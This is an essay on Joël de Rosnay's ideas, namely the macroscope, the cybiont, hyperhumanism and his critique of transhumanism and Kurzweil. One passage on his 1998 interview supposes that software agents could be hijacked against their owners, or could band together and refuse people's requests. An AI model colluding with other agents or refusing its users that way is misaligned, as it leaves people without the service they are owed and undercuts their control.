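# Joël de Rosnay on transhumanism and hyperhumanism

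## Who is Joël de Rosnay, and what ideas did hyperhumanism grow from?

Joël de Rosnay (born 1937) is a French biologist, science writer and futurist. He criticizes transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. In its place he proposes hyperhumanism (*hyperhumanisme*), in which people augment themselves collectively, through networks and artificial intelligence, and become more human instead of superhuman. He was using that word by 2015, but he had most of the ideas behind it by 1995 and a few of them by 1975.

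De Rosnay's doctorate was in organic and prebiotic chemistry, the chemistry that came before life, according to *De l'humain au cybionte*, Mebe Zoa's 2022 doctoral thesis on him at the University of Yaoundé I. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he was a research associate in biology and computer graphics, two fields that much of his later work drew on. His online CV, Crossroads to the Future's *Joël de Rosnay Resume*, also lists him as scientific attaché at the French embassy in the United States, scientific director of a venture capital group from 1971 to 1975, and director of research applications at the Institut Pasteur, the biomedical research institute in Paris, from 1975 to 1985. He later ran forecasting at the Cité des sciences et de l'industrie, the large science museum at La Villette in Paris, until June 2002, and stayed on as an adviser to its president.

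Most of these jobs were in applying and forecasting science. He reached the public through his books, first with *Les origines de la vie* (1966) and later with works on junk food (*La malbouffe*, 1979), personal computers (*Branchez-vous*, 1984) and epigenetics (*La Symphonie du vivant*, 2018).

### The macroscope and biotics

De Rosnay published *Le Macroscope* in 1975. The English edition, *The Macroscope* (de Rosnay, 1979), starts from two instruments, the microscope for the infinitely small and the telescope for the infinitely great. Nobody had an instrument for the "infinitely complex", so he proposed a symbolic one, a set of methods borrowed from many disciplines that filters out detail and brings out the links between things. The introduction also describes human society as a gigantic organism that its members cannot see, an image that matters for everything he wrote later. People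 using the macroscope are like cells looking at the organism that houses them, rather than biologists looking at a cell through a microscope.

De Rosnay calls the method the systemic approach. The book's second chapter, *The Systemic Revolution*, defines a system as "a set of elements in dynamic interaction, organized for a goal". An analyst takes a system apart and changes one variable at a time, which works when the parts interact weakly. In a cell, a city or an economy they interact strongly, so de Rosnay models reservoirs (whatever has accumulated), the flows that fill and empty them, and the feedback loops through which a result acts back on its cause. His most everyday example is a bank account. Savings earn interest, which adds to the savings, and debts grow in the same way. This is positive feedback, and a system with no other kind eventually explodes or seizes up. An owner who cuts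 spending whenever the balance drops supplies negative feedback, which steadies the account.

De Rosnay invented little of this and did not claim to have. In the chapter, he credits Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who named cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living beings and machines), and Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer whose computer models led to the Club of Rome's work on the limits to growth. Kirkus Reviews' review, *The Macroscope*, disputed the "new" in the book's subtitle for much the same reason. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *What is Cybernetics?* (2024) describes his approach as cybernetics "extended to bigger systems", which seems about right. In the introduction, de Rosnay warned readers that he distrusted "unitary theories that claim to explain everything" and offered his models only as starting points.

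He next turned to biotics (*biotique* in French), a word he coined in 1981, according to *Bibliographie sur la biotique*, a page on the website of his company, Biotics. The page describes biotics as the combination of biology and computing, including direct links between the human brain and computers. He explained his reasoning in a handbook chapter, *From Biotechnology to Biotics* (1984). DNA and proteins carry their information in a linear sequence of units, so a computer can store, search and compare them like text. Chemists had also learned to assemble such molecules with the units in any order. He concluded that biologists would write genetic programs as well as read them, and that engineers would build devices, perhaps whole computers, from molecules upwards.

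The first forecast has held up well, since sequence databases and synthetic genes are now ordinary laboratory tools. The second, that the age of the transistor would end in the 1980s, was wrong, since computers still run on silicon transistors. But de Rosnay's later work depends only on the premise that living things and computers both process information and can therefore be joined.

### The cybiont and the symbiotic human

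Twenty years after *Le Macroscope*, de Rosnay (1995) wrote in *L'homme symbiotique* that the macroscope, his symbolic instrument, had become real in the form of the computer. Through it he thought he could see a new form of life taking shape. In a passage from the English edition, quoted in the essay *Humans and their Machines*, he describes this life as "at once biological, mechanical, and electronic" and says that "we are its cells".

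He named this planetary organism of people, machines and networks the cybiont (*cybionte*), from cybernetics and biology. *Homo symbioticus*, Resch's (1999) review of the German edition, describes its anatomy. Factories, markets, roads and communication networks serve as its organs, metabolism and nerves. It feeds on carbohydrates, fossil fuels and electricity, and the Internet is the embryo of its brain. The organism can also fall ill, and the review describes global warming as its fever.

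De Rosnay thinks people relate to the cybiont as cells relate to a body. Each cell does its own work and helps keep the body alive without any awareness of it. In an interview with Casalegno (1998), *Une vision du futur*, he compared people to enzymes in a first cell the size of the planet, working without an overall plan on a structure that goes beyond them. He also said they were on the way to becoming "neurons of the Earth". A neuron does very little by itself, and a brain's abilities depend on the signals that pass between neurons. In a column for the French magazine *L'Obs*, de Rosnay (2015) gave the examples of people and machines together monitoring the weather, trading shares and controlling road traffic in real time, which no single brain or computer could manage.

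He also had a theory of how such organisms arise, which he called symbionomics. Parts such as molecules, ants or traders organise themselves, then they and their surroundings change one another and become interdependent. A more complex whole emerges, which serves as a part in the next round. In 1998 he presented this as a unified theory covering everything from elementary particles to human societies, although in *The Macroscope* he had considered such theories dangerous.

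It is hard to tell how literally he means this. He described the cybiont to Casalegno as a hypothetical model and a useful metaphor, which people can use by imagining the organism, working backwards to the present, and picking the steps that lead to a good version of it. But in the same answer he said that it already existed in a primitive state. By 2015 he was writing that it "has started living in symbiosis with us", with no mention of metaphor. The difference matters because a metaphor can help people choose a direction, but it gives them no reason to predict that human beings will cooperate as cells do.

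Biologists use "symbiosis" for relationships between living species, often ones that benefit both. De Rosnay told Casalegno that, for convenience, he also used the word for people's ties with computers and cities. In Québec Science's *Demain le symbionet* (2011), the interviewer pointed out that the term is usually restricted to relationships that benefit both sides and asked what people and the Web would each gain.

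The symbiotic human lives in this close, mutually useful connection with the cybiont. When Casalegno asked whether the human of the future would be a cyborg, a superman or a biorobot, de Rosnay rejected all three in favour of "simply" the symbiotic human, the partner of a system that people have built outside themselves by extending their brains, senses and muscles. A cyborg becomes more capable than his neighbours by taking the machine into his own body, whereas a symbiotic human gains by being connected to them. For de Rosnay, the difference is whether the improvement goes to one individual or to a network that everybody shares. Having an implant does not determine which of the two a person is, since biotics included brain–computer links from the start, and Publishers Weekly's *The Symbiotic Man* (2000), a review of the English edition, mentions that the book discusses them.

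In the most concrete part of the 1998 interview, de Rosnay described "intelligent agents", software that would sort its user's mail, settle appointments with other agents, follow share prices and buy goods within its permissions. He expected these agents to live in symbiosis with people and to outnumber every other kind of electronic being on the networks. His description largely fits the AI agents of 2026. He also warned that somebody could hijack an agent and use its knowledge against its owner, and that agents in a difficult negotiation might band together and refuse people's requests.

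In *The Symbiotic Man*, de Rosnay (2000) wrote that "the great challenge of the future will not be technical; it will be human." Resch admired much of the book but disagreed with him on this point. De Rosnay argued that orthodox economics rewards people for pursuing private interests, so each person uses up nature without paying for it, and individually sensible choices add up to a result nobody wants. He proposed regulation, such as putting a price on ecological damage and subtracting the natural capital used up from gross domestic product. He also called for a "new humanism" of solidarity, which he expected to grow largely by itself as networks connected people's brains.

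Resch raises the free-rider problem. A true egoist does best when everyone else shows restraint and he does not, and being connected to them gives him no reason to change. Resch adds that if people could see at once how they ought to act, they would not need the regulation and education de Rosnay asks for. Publishers Weekly likewise thought de Rosnay overestimated people's readiness to give up private interests for distant common goals. Biology supports the reviewers. Strangers on a network have much less in common than the cells in a body, which cooperate largely because they carry the same genes, and even some of those cells turn cancerous.

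### Metaman and the global brain

The American biologist Gregory Stock had described a similar idea in *Metaman* (1993), a book about a superorganism of people and machines that he, too, welcomed. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, the Belgian systems scientist Heylighen (2011) places both men in a long line of writers who have seen society as a living thing. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher, held that society was an organism with no central consciousness, since every member feels and thinks for himself. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, thought that evolution was wrapping the earth in a layer of shared thought and heading for a final convergence of consciousness, the Omega Point. De Rosnay named Teilhard as a predecessor in 1998.

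Heylighen reports that this tradition has critics on both the left and the right. Marxists object that describing society as a body hides conflict and protects whoever is in charge. Free-market liberals dislike treating individuals as cells subordinate to a collective, which they associate with totalitarianism. De Rosnay is open to both objections because he compares people to cells and neurons.

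Heylighen is an ally of de Rosnay. He and the mathematician Ben Goertzel, who first made contact in 1996, founded the Global Brain Group, which de Rosnay and Stock joined. But Heylighen wants mechanisms, and in an earlier paper, *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he complained that de Rosnay, Stock and others stay "mostly on the level of metaphor". He and Johan Bollen designed algorithms for a web that learns. When many readers follow the same chain of links, the web reinforces the chain and eventually replaces it with a single link, much as use strengthens a connection between neurons.

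He also acknowledges the problem of free riders, which by his account none of the group's other researchers had tackled. In 1995, he and the social scientist Donald Campbell suggested that a shared culture, and the pressure to conform that comes with it, could keep free riders in check, though this remedy has its own drawbacks. He notes that evolutionary biologists consider the step from competing individuals to a cooperating whole rare and difficult, and conclude that humanity is not yet a superorganism. Their position is more cautious and better supported than de Rosnay's.

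### Transhumanism

Transhumanists share de Rosnay's confidence in technology but apply it mainly to the individual. Mebe Zoa's glossary defines transhumanism as a movement that believes it is possible and desirable to fundamentally improve the human condition, above all by developing and spreading techniques that eliminate ageing and increase people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities.

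In 2015, de Rosnay repeated the usual account that the British biologist Julian Huxley coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957. In *Les origines idéologiques du transhumanisme*, the French historian Dounot (2020) traces it back to May 1939, when the engineer Jean Coutrot presented a "précis de transhumanisme" to a study centre on human problems. Coutrot wanted to steer and speed up human evolution towards higher types. Dounot fiercely opposes transhumanism, but on this point he draws on research by Olivier Dard and Alexandre Moatti, and Moatti (2017) also refers to the word's French history.

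Huxley had already used the word "transhumanism" in a 1951 lecture, and he meant something milder than most people mean by it now. He thought the human species would transcend itself, with "man remaining man", by realising new possibilities of its own nature. De Rosnay could agree with that. The resemblance is partly historical, because Teilhard influenced both transhumanism and hyperhumanism. Coutrot was struck by the parallels between Teilhard's thought and his own, and Huxley wrote the preface to the 1959 English translation of Teilhard's best-known book.

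In the 1970s the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who wrote as FM-2030, proposed a more radical version of transhumanism, in which implants that feel no pain would replace the body's animal organs. In 1998 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association, which gave the movement an organisation and a public declaration.

Some transhumanists hope to leave the body behind altogether through mind uploading, the proposed copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. In the usual version, scientists would scan the brain in enough detail to record how its cells connect and behave, rebuild that structure as a program, and run it. Nobody has done this with a human being, and philosophers disagree about whether the program would be the same person or a copy with that person's memories. This question does not affect de Rosnay's scheme, because the cybiont's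 cells are living people who keep their bodies.

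## Why does de Rosnay reject transhumanism, and how far does he differ from Kurzweil?

De Rosnay set out his case against transhumanism in an opinion column for *L'Obs* on 26 April 2015. The column drew on a lecture about the "Utopia of Transhumanism" that he gave on 3 February at the Grand Orient de France, the country's largest Masonic organisation. He began by responding to warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk that AI could come to dominate humanity. He presented transhumanism as the wrong remedy for that danger. Its followers, he wrote, hope to keep up with AI by turning individuals into superhumans.

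He then asked whether transhumanism is a humanism, by which he meant any thought that gives priority to developing essential human qualities and affirms the dignity and worth of every individual. Transhumanism, he wrote, "often appears as an elitist, egotistical and narcissistic process". It was elitist, he argued, because only a privileged few could pay for changes to their bodies or brains. It was egotistical because whatever comes from nature must return to nature, and life and death are inseparable throughout evolution. It was narcissistic because the quest for immortality could set young and old against each other over resources and power. Superhumans might rule subhumans, like the Alphas and Gammas of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

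Two of these reasons poorly support the adjectives they are meant to justify. That death is natural does not make it selfish to want to avoid dying, and a war between generations would be a bad result of seeking immortality, not a sign of self-love. The worry about castes belongs with elitism.

De Rosnay also conceded that "we must respect transhumanist advances", because with critical reflection they could push back the limits of the body, lengthen lives and help society evolve for the better. Two years later he was blunter, saying in Logean's *L'avenir de l'humanité réside dans l'intelligence collective augmentée* (2017), an interview for the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps*, that transhumanist ideology rests on narcissistic, elitist and selfish values. At about the same time he told The Agility Effect, a website of the engineering company VINCI Energies, that transhumanism itself is narcissistic,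 elitist and selfish. He used the contrast between transhumanism and hyperhumanism as the title of a later article in a bioethics journal, *Transhumanisme ou hyperhumanisme ?* (2018). *Mythanalyse du transhumanisme* (2018), in the same issue, also proposes hyperhumanism and describes the stories of self-appointed engineer-prophets as naive and toxic.

### Who could pay

Transhumanists usually answer the charge of elitism by saying that prices fall. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor, futurist and the movement's best-known forecaster, often cites mobile phones. The first ones were expensive and worked badly, and most people in the world now have a much better one. De Rosnay cannot easily dispute this, since the phone is his own favourite example of augmentation. Smartphones "make us augmented humans", he told The Agility Effect, and in 2011 he told Québec Science that there were already 5.8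 billion mobile phones for 6.5 billion people.

But phones became cheap because factories make them by the billion. A brain implant needs a surgeon, and several of the gene therapies now on sale cost more than two million dollars per patient. A delay could also matter more than it did with phones, because somebody who gets a better memory ten years before his neighbours can use it to grow richer and buy the next improvement first. Whether the gap closes depends on whether that advantage grows faster than the price falls, which nobody can know yet for technologies that do not exist.

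In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), James Hughes, an American sociologist and former executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, argued for a "democratic transhumanism" in which access to enhancement would not depend on price. The state would check that enhancements are safe, and public health care would provide them to anybody who wants them. Hughes wrote against both the libertarians in his own movement and people who would ban enhancement. If his scheme worked, it would remove the grounds for de Rosnay's complaint while keeping every aim of transhumanism.

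Hughes may not be typical. The French philosopher Besnier (2023), in *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain*, says that transhumanists are generally libertarians who regard the state as outdated, and he names Musk and Zoltan Istvan, who tried to run for US president as a transhumanist. Still, some people sympathetic to transhumanism share the concern, and the Belgian philosopher Hottois (2013), in *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, examined ethical, social and political difficulties they had raised. Elitism is a fair charge against the libertarian wing, but it concerns who gets the enhancements, not whether they are worth having.

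Cheap enhancement would create a different problem, the pressure to use it. The French mathematician and philosopher Olivier Rey (2019) illustrates this with doping in his talk *L'avenir du transhumanisme*. Heavy doping shortens an athlete's life. But if a good ranking is his only way out of poverty, and poverty would shorten his life even more, he has to take the drugs. Rey expects implants to follow the same path as bank cards and phones, which began as conveniences and soon became necessary for ordinary life. Free access would not help, because the pressure on each person rises as more people enhance themselves.

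This is a better argument against individual enhancement than any in the 2015 column, but it counts against de Rosnay's networks too. In 2011 he told Québec Science that he expected an "optional symbiosis", which people could leave at times to live unplugged. It is already hard to bank or travel without a phone, which is a reason to doubt that the symbiosis would be optional.

### Death and the generations

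De Rosnay's remark about returning to nature is relevant to what transhumanists want, but it is a weak argument, since harmful things such as smallpox also came from nature. Evolution needs generations to replace one another, but that fact about populations doesn't oblige any individual to die. Wanting longer lives for everybody, as Hughes does, isn't egotistical either.

De Rosnay does not hold to the return-to-nature argument himself. He welcomed longer life expectancy in the same column, and in 2017 he told Logean that body sensors would give each person a "health dashboard" and shift medicine from treatment to prevention. If he accepts lives of a hundred years, he needs a reason to reject much longer ones. Returning to nature is not such a reason, because a person who dies at three hundred also returns to nature, and even people who never aged would eventually die of accidents, infections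 or violence.

The conflict he predicts between young and old is a more serious concern. If people stopped dying of old age, the old could keep their houses, shares and posts indefinitely. But past experience is fairly reassuring. Life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, and societies have adapted with pensions, retirement ages and smaller families. An economy has no fixed number of jobs for the old to use up. De Rosnay was almost 80 when Logean met him, and he still surfed for hours at a stretch and worked as an adviser, which did little to shut out the young.

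This reassurance is weaker for the most powerful and the richest people. Death has removed many dictators whom neither elections nor rivals could remove, and compound interest would favour anyone who had been saving for two centuries. Term limits and wealth taxes could limit such power and wealth instead, but the people able to introduce them would often be the ones they targeted. So longer lives need not block the young, but they would wherever a society now relies on death to free up positions and wealth. Like the charge of elitism, this objection is about who holds the advantages, so a transhumanist can accept it and still want a longer life.

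De Rosnay has another objection, this one to the movement's aims. He argues that transhumanism leads to an impasse because it concentrates on the individual. Rey agrees, saying that transhumanists want to augment human beings one by one and do not ask what a society of augmented people would look like, so that for them "the social question does not exist". Rey's criticism is unfair to Hughes but true of much transhumanist writing. De Rosnay differs from Kurzweil mostly over this focus on the individual.

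### Kurzweil's programme

According to Hochman (2016), in *the Playboy interview*, many people think Kurzweil a prophet and a few think him "completely nuts". His method is simple. Each generation of tools helps engineers build the next one, so the amount of computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially, and he extends the curve. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he kept the two main dates from his earlier books, 2029 and 2045, and filled in the years between them:

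- By 2029, AI matches human beings across intellectual tasks and passes a demanding Turing test, in which judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's.
- Around 2030, the most diligent people reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which a year of medical research adds at least a year to their remaining life expectancy.
- During the 2030s, microscopic robots travel through the brain's capillaries and connect the upper layers of the neocortex to computers in the cloud.
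- In the early 2040s, similar robots copy the memories and personality of a living person, which makes mind uploading possible.
- By 2045 comes the singularity, a period in which machine intelligence grows so fast that it transforms human life and people merge with it.

In *Ray Kurzweil*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview recorded before the book came out, Kurzweil expected people to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold" by 2045. He also has a personal stake in the timetable. Up@dawn 2.0's *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), a blog's reprint of a press interview from spring 2024, introduces him as a 76-year-old who "rejects death" and hopes to live indefinitely.

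Kurzweil has predicted the speed of AI better than de Rosnay. In 1999, he first predicted human-level AI by 2029, a date that seemed wild to most researchers then but no longer does in late 2026. De Rosnay wrote in 2015 that AI was "still undeveloped" and that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, did not apply to it. *Transhumanisme*, an opinion piece in CNRS Le Journal, published by the French national research centre, is too sweeping in dismissing all the transhumanists' predictions as false.

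His forecasts about the body are much less reliable. Today's brain implants are electrodes that surgeons place in or on the brain, and no robot of the kind he describes exists. Medicine also moves more slowly than computing because researchers have to wait to see how treatments affect patients. Kurzweil expects AI to shorten the wait by testing drugs on simulated bodies, but researchers would still have to observe real people over time to confirm that a cure for ageing worked.

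### The singularity and the Omega Point

De Rosnay also dislikes the singularity's religious overtones. In the 2015 column he found "hints of sacredness" in it and linked it to old ideas of the apocalypse and the last judgement. *Thought Experiments*, a 2005 interview with Kurzweil in Asimov's Science Fiction, had already opened with the interviewer unsure whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one. Besnier compares transhumanists to the Gnostics, early Christian-era sects who thought that a clumsy or malicious god had botched the Creation and that someone would have to redo it.

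Yet de Rosnay ended the same column on Teilhard's Omega Point. He described collective intelligence as the final stage of the complexity and awareness "towards which the universe is heading", and called it an Omega Point "rather than a point of Singularity". This is at least as religious as anything in Kurzweil, since Teilhard identified the Omega Point with Christ. Kurzweil's account of evolution ends similarly, with intelligence spreading through the cosmos until the universe "wakes up". But Kurzweil gives dates, so people will be able to check his predictions in 2030 and 2046, while de Rosnay gives no date for the Omega Point and no sign by which people would recognise it.

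A person could reach Kurzweil's singularity ahead of his neighbours or without them, whereas Teilhard thought that consciousness would converge as a whole and that people would become more fully themselves by uniting. Teilhard's view suits de Rosnay's preference for the collective, but the people de Rosnay opposes can also draw on it. Besnier notes that the writer Jean-Michel Truong took a title from Teilhard, *Totalement inhumaine* (2001), for a book in which evolution gradually frees consciousness from the weight of the body.

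### Implants and mind uploading

De Rosnay's predictions about technology are close to Kurzweil's. In 2017, just after Musk announced Neuralink, his brain-implant company, Logean asked de Rosnay about putting processors in the brain. De Rosnay was not surprised and said he had been talking about such things since 1982. He expected that engineers would soon place probes and processors in neurons, and that people could then reprogram parts of the brain from outside. He also expected that, with the help of AI, a brain would carry out tasks "learned in an instant", as if its owner had downloaded an application. When asked in the same interview who embodied intelligence, he named Teilhard, Musk, Bergson and Camus.

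Nobody knows how to do what he described. A skill is stored in the strengths of a vast number of connections between neurons, which differ from one brain to the next. Current implants are far better at reading a few signals than at writing anything so detailed.

He had been warier in 2011, when he told Québec Science that the greatest risk was information entering the brain from outside without the person's awareness. Somebody could trigger hormones that made a person feel pleased during a contract negotiation or an interrogation, which he called the dream of the secret services. In 2017 he welcomed the transfer of information into the brain without repeating this warning, although instant learning would require the same access he had feared.

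De Rosnay does not discuss mind uploading in the 2015 column or in the interviews of 2011 and 2017. He came closest in *Le Temps*, where he said the aim was not to turn people into immortal, super-intelligent robots, an image he called a transhumanist fantasy. A direct exchange between him and Kurzweil is also hard to find, and he names Kurzweil only once in the column, as the man to whom the singularity is dear. He would probably reject uploading because a copy made to save one person would benefit only that person. His own "virtual immortality" preserves what people have thought and made, but the people still die. Nothing in his view of biology rules uploading out, however. Kurzweil treats a person as a pattern of information that could move to another material, and biotics starts from the same premise.

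De Rosnay and Kurzweil therefore disagree mostly about who should be augmented and for what purpose. De Rosnay told The Agility Effect that his humanism starts from "a human brain that is hyperconnected via a global network", which could also describe Kurzweil's link to the cloud. Kurzweil wants the link so that a person can think faster and go on living, while de Rosnay wants it to give people more time for others, for generosity and for solidarity. Since the same implant could serve either purpose, de Rosnay has to explain who would own the network, who could write to the brain, and why connected people would use their new abilities to help one another.

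### French critics who go further

Rey and Besnier object to much that de Rosnay and Kurzweil have in common. Rey calls three promises "not serious": immortality, mind uploading and the symbiosis of human and machine. Symbiosis is de Rosnay's own programme. Rey thinks all three promises come from taking a metaphor literally. People first called computers electronic brains, then began to think of the brain as a computer made of meat, and concluded that they could upgrade it with extra parts. He argues that thinking actually involves the whole body, including the hormones that help people make decisions.

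He goes too far in saying that uploading makes no sense to any real brain specialist, since some neuroscientists take it seriously as a distant possibility. Symbiosis is also more than a metaphor, because paralysed people already use implants to move cursors and produce speech. Rey is more convincing about what companies stand to gain. He describes a study in which Verily, Google's health company, planned to follow 10,000 people for at least four years with a sensor watch and a long series of tests. He expects modest benefits and a great deal of worry, and says that a healthy person is one who does not think about his health. De Rosnay's health dashboard relies on much the same technology, but he views it favourably.

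Besnier objects to transhumanism on moral grounds. In *L'offensive transhumaniste contre la naissance* (2026), he asks of any technology that alters human beings whether people would live better with it. In the 2023 talk, he argued that abolishing birth, suffering, illness, ageing and death would abolish the human being, and he called for a humanism that accepts limits and vulnerability. He also denied that transhumanists are heirs of the Enlightenment, because they hope for a mutation that breaks with humanity rather than progress that preserves it.

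The same criticism could also be made of de Rosnay. He wrote in 2015 that symbiosis would make people "mutants of a new age" and even "suprahuman", which is hard to reconcile with his promise to make them more human. Besnier also criticises the British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick, who hopes to replace language with direct communication between brains. In 2011 de Rosnay looked ahead to a time when people's bodies would communicate directly with one another, as in a neural network.

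But Besnier's list would also count against anaesthetics and vaccines, which have removed a great deal of suffering and illness while leaving the people who benefit as human as their ancestors were. He needs to show where relieving suffering and illness becomes abolishing them. De Rosnay has the same difficulty, because he accepts longer lives and brain implants but rejects immortality without saying where the line falls.

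## What is hyperhumanism, and how is it supposed to come about?

In his 2015 column, de Rosnay introduced hyperhumanism as "another path" that AI could help people take. He thought people's symbiosis with one another and with digital machines could make human characteristics "even more human than evolution has produced".

De Rosnay therefore uses "hyperhumanism" for both a technical arrangement, in which networks and AI connect people, and the moral improvement he expects from it. He has said much more about the arrangement than about why it would lead to the improvement. The artist and philosopher Hervé Fischer uses the same word for a different programme, a utopia with a planetary ethics, in *L'âge hyper humaniste pour une éthique planétaire* (De l'Aube, 2020).

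### From working with AI to symbiosis

In 2017, de Rosnay told Logean that hyperhumanism would come about in two steps. In the first, people live "in complementarity" with AI, which he thought 18-to-25-year-olds were already doing. He said that the smartphone was a prosthesis for them, and that someone starting a company could be its accountant, promoter and marketing agent just by downloading apps. An accounting app in 2017 still needed an owner who understood accounts, but AI agents have since made his example more realistic.

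The next stage is symbiosis, in which interfaces on the skin, in clothes or inside the head would pass signals directly from the body to machines, so that people no longer had to pick up a device and ask it for something. De Rosnay expected this to produce augmented collective intelligence over the following decades, meaning the problem-solving ability of many people linked to one another and to AI. In 2011 he had divided the process into finer stages, saying that intelligence on the network was becoming "connective", would then be "collaborative" and would gradually become "collective", though he added that one had to hope for this last stage.

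De Rosnay told Casalegno in 1998 that most group work consists of individual pieces that somebody fits together afterwards. In the collective stage, he wanted groups to create together from the start, in organisations with fewer layers of command, and he asked how to "catalyse" this without imposing rules. His examples of tools were email, the Internet and groupware (software for shared work).

The moral improvement comes last. De Rosnay told Logean that competition, selfishness and centralisation inhibit certain "compartments" of the brain, and that augmented collective intelligence would open them. Flagey's *What will humanity be like tomorrow?*, an undated lecture announcement from the Brussels arts centre, quotes him in nearly the same words. In 2015 he had listed fraternity, altruism, empathy and solidarity among the feelings that might grow.

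Neuroscientists know of no compartments in the brain for altruism that competition keeps shut. A more plausible version is that people who have to fight for a living have little time or energy left for others, and would give more if machines did some of their work. De Rosnay's examples fit this version. In 1998 he said software agents would take over a secretary's routine tasks and leave her the ones that need human contact. In 2017 he said AI would give doctors a complete view of a patient's file minutes before the consultation, leaving them time to form a bond with the patient.

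But the employer usually decides what happens to the time AI frees up. A hospital could use those minutes to book another patient, and a company could dismiss the secretary.

De Rosnay has had doubts of his own. In *Inventons une cyberdémocratie pour accompagner la civilisation du numérique*, a column for *Le Monde*, de Rosnay and Novel (2013) asked whether "augmented" men and women were happier or wiser. They also wondered whether people on social networks were building a community or were "alone together", the title of a book by the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle. They took hope from young people who shared things instead of owning them, and who applied the habits of the Web to transport, food and work. Some of that sharing soon became big business. When The Agility Effect interviewed de Rosnay and Hervé Adam of VINCI Energies about four years later, Adam cited Uber and Airbnb as commercial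 powerhouses that own nothing but algorithms. Those companies connected many people without making them less competitive.

### Virtual immortality

De Rosnay offers the network as a substitute for the biological immortality that many transhumanists want. He wrote in 2015 that humanity could pass on the ideas and knowledge it has built up over millennia, which would give everyone "a kind of virtual immortality". People alive today would benefit from one another's inventions almost in real time, and later generations would inherit them.

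De Rosnay had explained the reasoning to Casalegno in 1998. A composer may need months to write a symphony, but networks can send copies around the world instantly. Anyone who uses a copy saves those months, so de Rosnay called information "potential time" and said that to create is to save time. In his account, the creator builds up a capital whose interest is the time other people save, and can leave that capital to later generations. When thousands of programmers work together on the Internet, the time saved adds up.

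This explains well why free software and online encyclopedias are so valuable. Language models take the idea further, because a reader can ask a question and get an answer drawn from a large part of what people have written, without knowing which book contains it.

"Immortality" is still a misleading word for it, because the people themselves die. People also wouldn't benefit equally, because most leave little that strangers want to reuse. Someone who spent twenty years nursing a sick relative would leave almost nothing on the network, although nursing is much closer than writing software to the solidarity de Rosnay hopes for.

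### The reply to Hawking and Gates

De Rosnay also uses hyperhumanism to answer Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete with AI. De Rosnay calls this reasoning Malthusian. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows by multiplication (2, 4, 8) and food supply only by addition (2, 4, 6), so food must run short. As de Rosnay told The Agility Effect, Malthus was wrong about the food supply. In de Rosnay's view, Hawking and Gates are right that AI grows exponentially but wrong to treat the brain's development as linear, because a brain that works with AI, "first in tandem then in symbiosis", also develops exponentially.

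De Rosnay's criticism of Gates is weak, since Gates had said only that AI would become strong enough within decades to be a concern. The comparison with Malthus is also incomplete. Malthus's forecast failed partly because farmers learned to grow far more food and partly because people began to have fewer children. The counterpart to having fewer children would be a slowdown in AI, which is not part of de Rosnay's argument. People also ate the extra food themselves, whereas it is unclear how much of the combined growth of a brain and an AI belongs to the brain.

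Suppose a person's ability stays at 100, while an AI's starts at 1 and doubles every year. If the two abilities add, as when the person and the AI work through separate piles of documents, the total after *n* years is 100 + 2ⁿ. If they multiply, as when the AI drafts designs and the person's judgement determines how much each draft is worth, the total is 100 × 2ⁿ.

| Year | AI alone | Person + AI | Person's share of the sum | Person × AI | AI × a second AI |
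|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | 99% | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 132 | 76% | 3,200 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 128 | 228 | 44% | 12,800 | 16,384 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,124 | 9% | 102,400 | 1,048,576 |

If the abilities multiply, the person stays indispensable, because zero times 1,024 is zero. A person who improves by 10% also raises the whole result by 10%. If the abilities add, the same improvement in year ten raises the total by less than 1%, and removing the person would barely reduce it.

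Yet the total rises steeply in both cases, so de Rosnay's claim that people and AI together grow exponentially is true even when the human share is 9% and falling, which is close to what Hawking feared. To answer Hawking, de Rosnay would have to show that human and machine abilities multiply each other, which he does not try to do. Researchers can test this by comparing how people, AI, and the two together perform on the same task.

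Even multiplication would not be enough to keep people indispensable. In the last column of the table, a second AI takes the person's role and becomes the better partner in year seven. People stay indispensable only if they contribute something that AI cannot. De Rosnay told The Agility Effect that human intelligence is made up of emotions, complex values and symbols, which machines cannot fully grasp. But in 2015 he had written that it is "not difficult to imagine" robots that are sensitive, empathetic and even intuitive.

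He could object that human ability would not stay at 100, since he expected symbiosis to open unknown dimensions of the brain. If human ability also doubled every year, the human share would never fall, but there is no sign of brains improving at anything like that rate. What people can do with a phone is also poor evidence of what they can do without one.

### Is a person like a cell?

Many people fear losing themselves in such a network, and de Rosnay answers with a comparison from biology. In the 2015 column, he wrote that a blood or liver cell is much more itself inside the body than in a dish of nutrient solution. He derived this from "differentiation integration laws", by which parts become more distinct as a larger whole brings them together. He said the same of the useful microbes that live in the body. By analogy, he argued, people in close symbiosis would develop sides of the brain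 that the struggle to survive now obscures.

De Rosnay is right about liver cells, which lose many of their specialised functions within days in a dish. Red blood cells, his first example, are less encouraging, because they become more themselves only in the sense that they do their job for the body better. A human red blood cell matures by expelling its nucleus, and its DNA with it, which leaves more room for the protein that carries oxygen. It then cannot divide and dies in about four months.

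Bodies also depend on the death of some of their cells. Tens of billions of an adult's cells destroy themselves every day. An embryo's fingers separate because the cells between them die, and immune cells kill virus-infected cells. This doesn't wrong the cells, which have no wishes or plans, but a society that treated its members this way would be monstrous. Cells also can't choose their work, and a society that assigned people to fixed functions would look like the castes of *Brave New World*, which de Rosnay had raised as an objection to transhumanism.

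His other example, the microbes, supports his argument better. A gut bacterium has its own genome and reproduces independently, and its partnership with the body works because both usually benefit. A human network like this would be a looser union, whose members had separate interests and needed reasons to cooperate.

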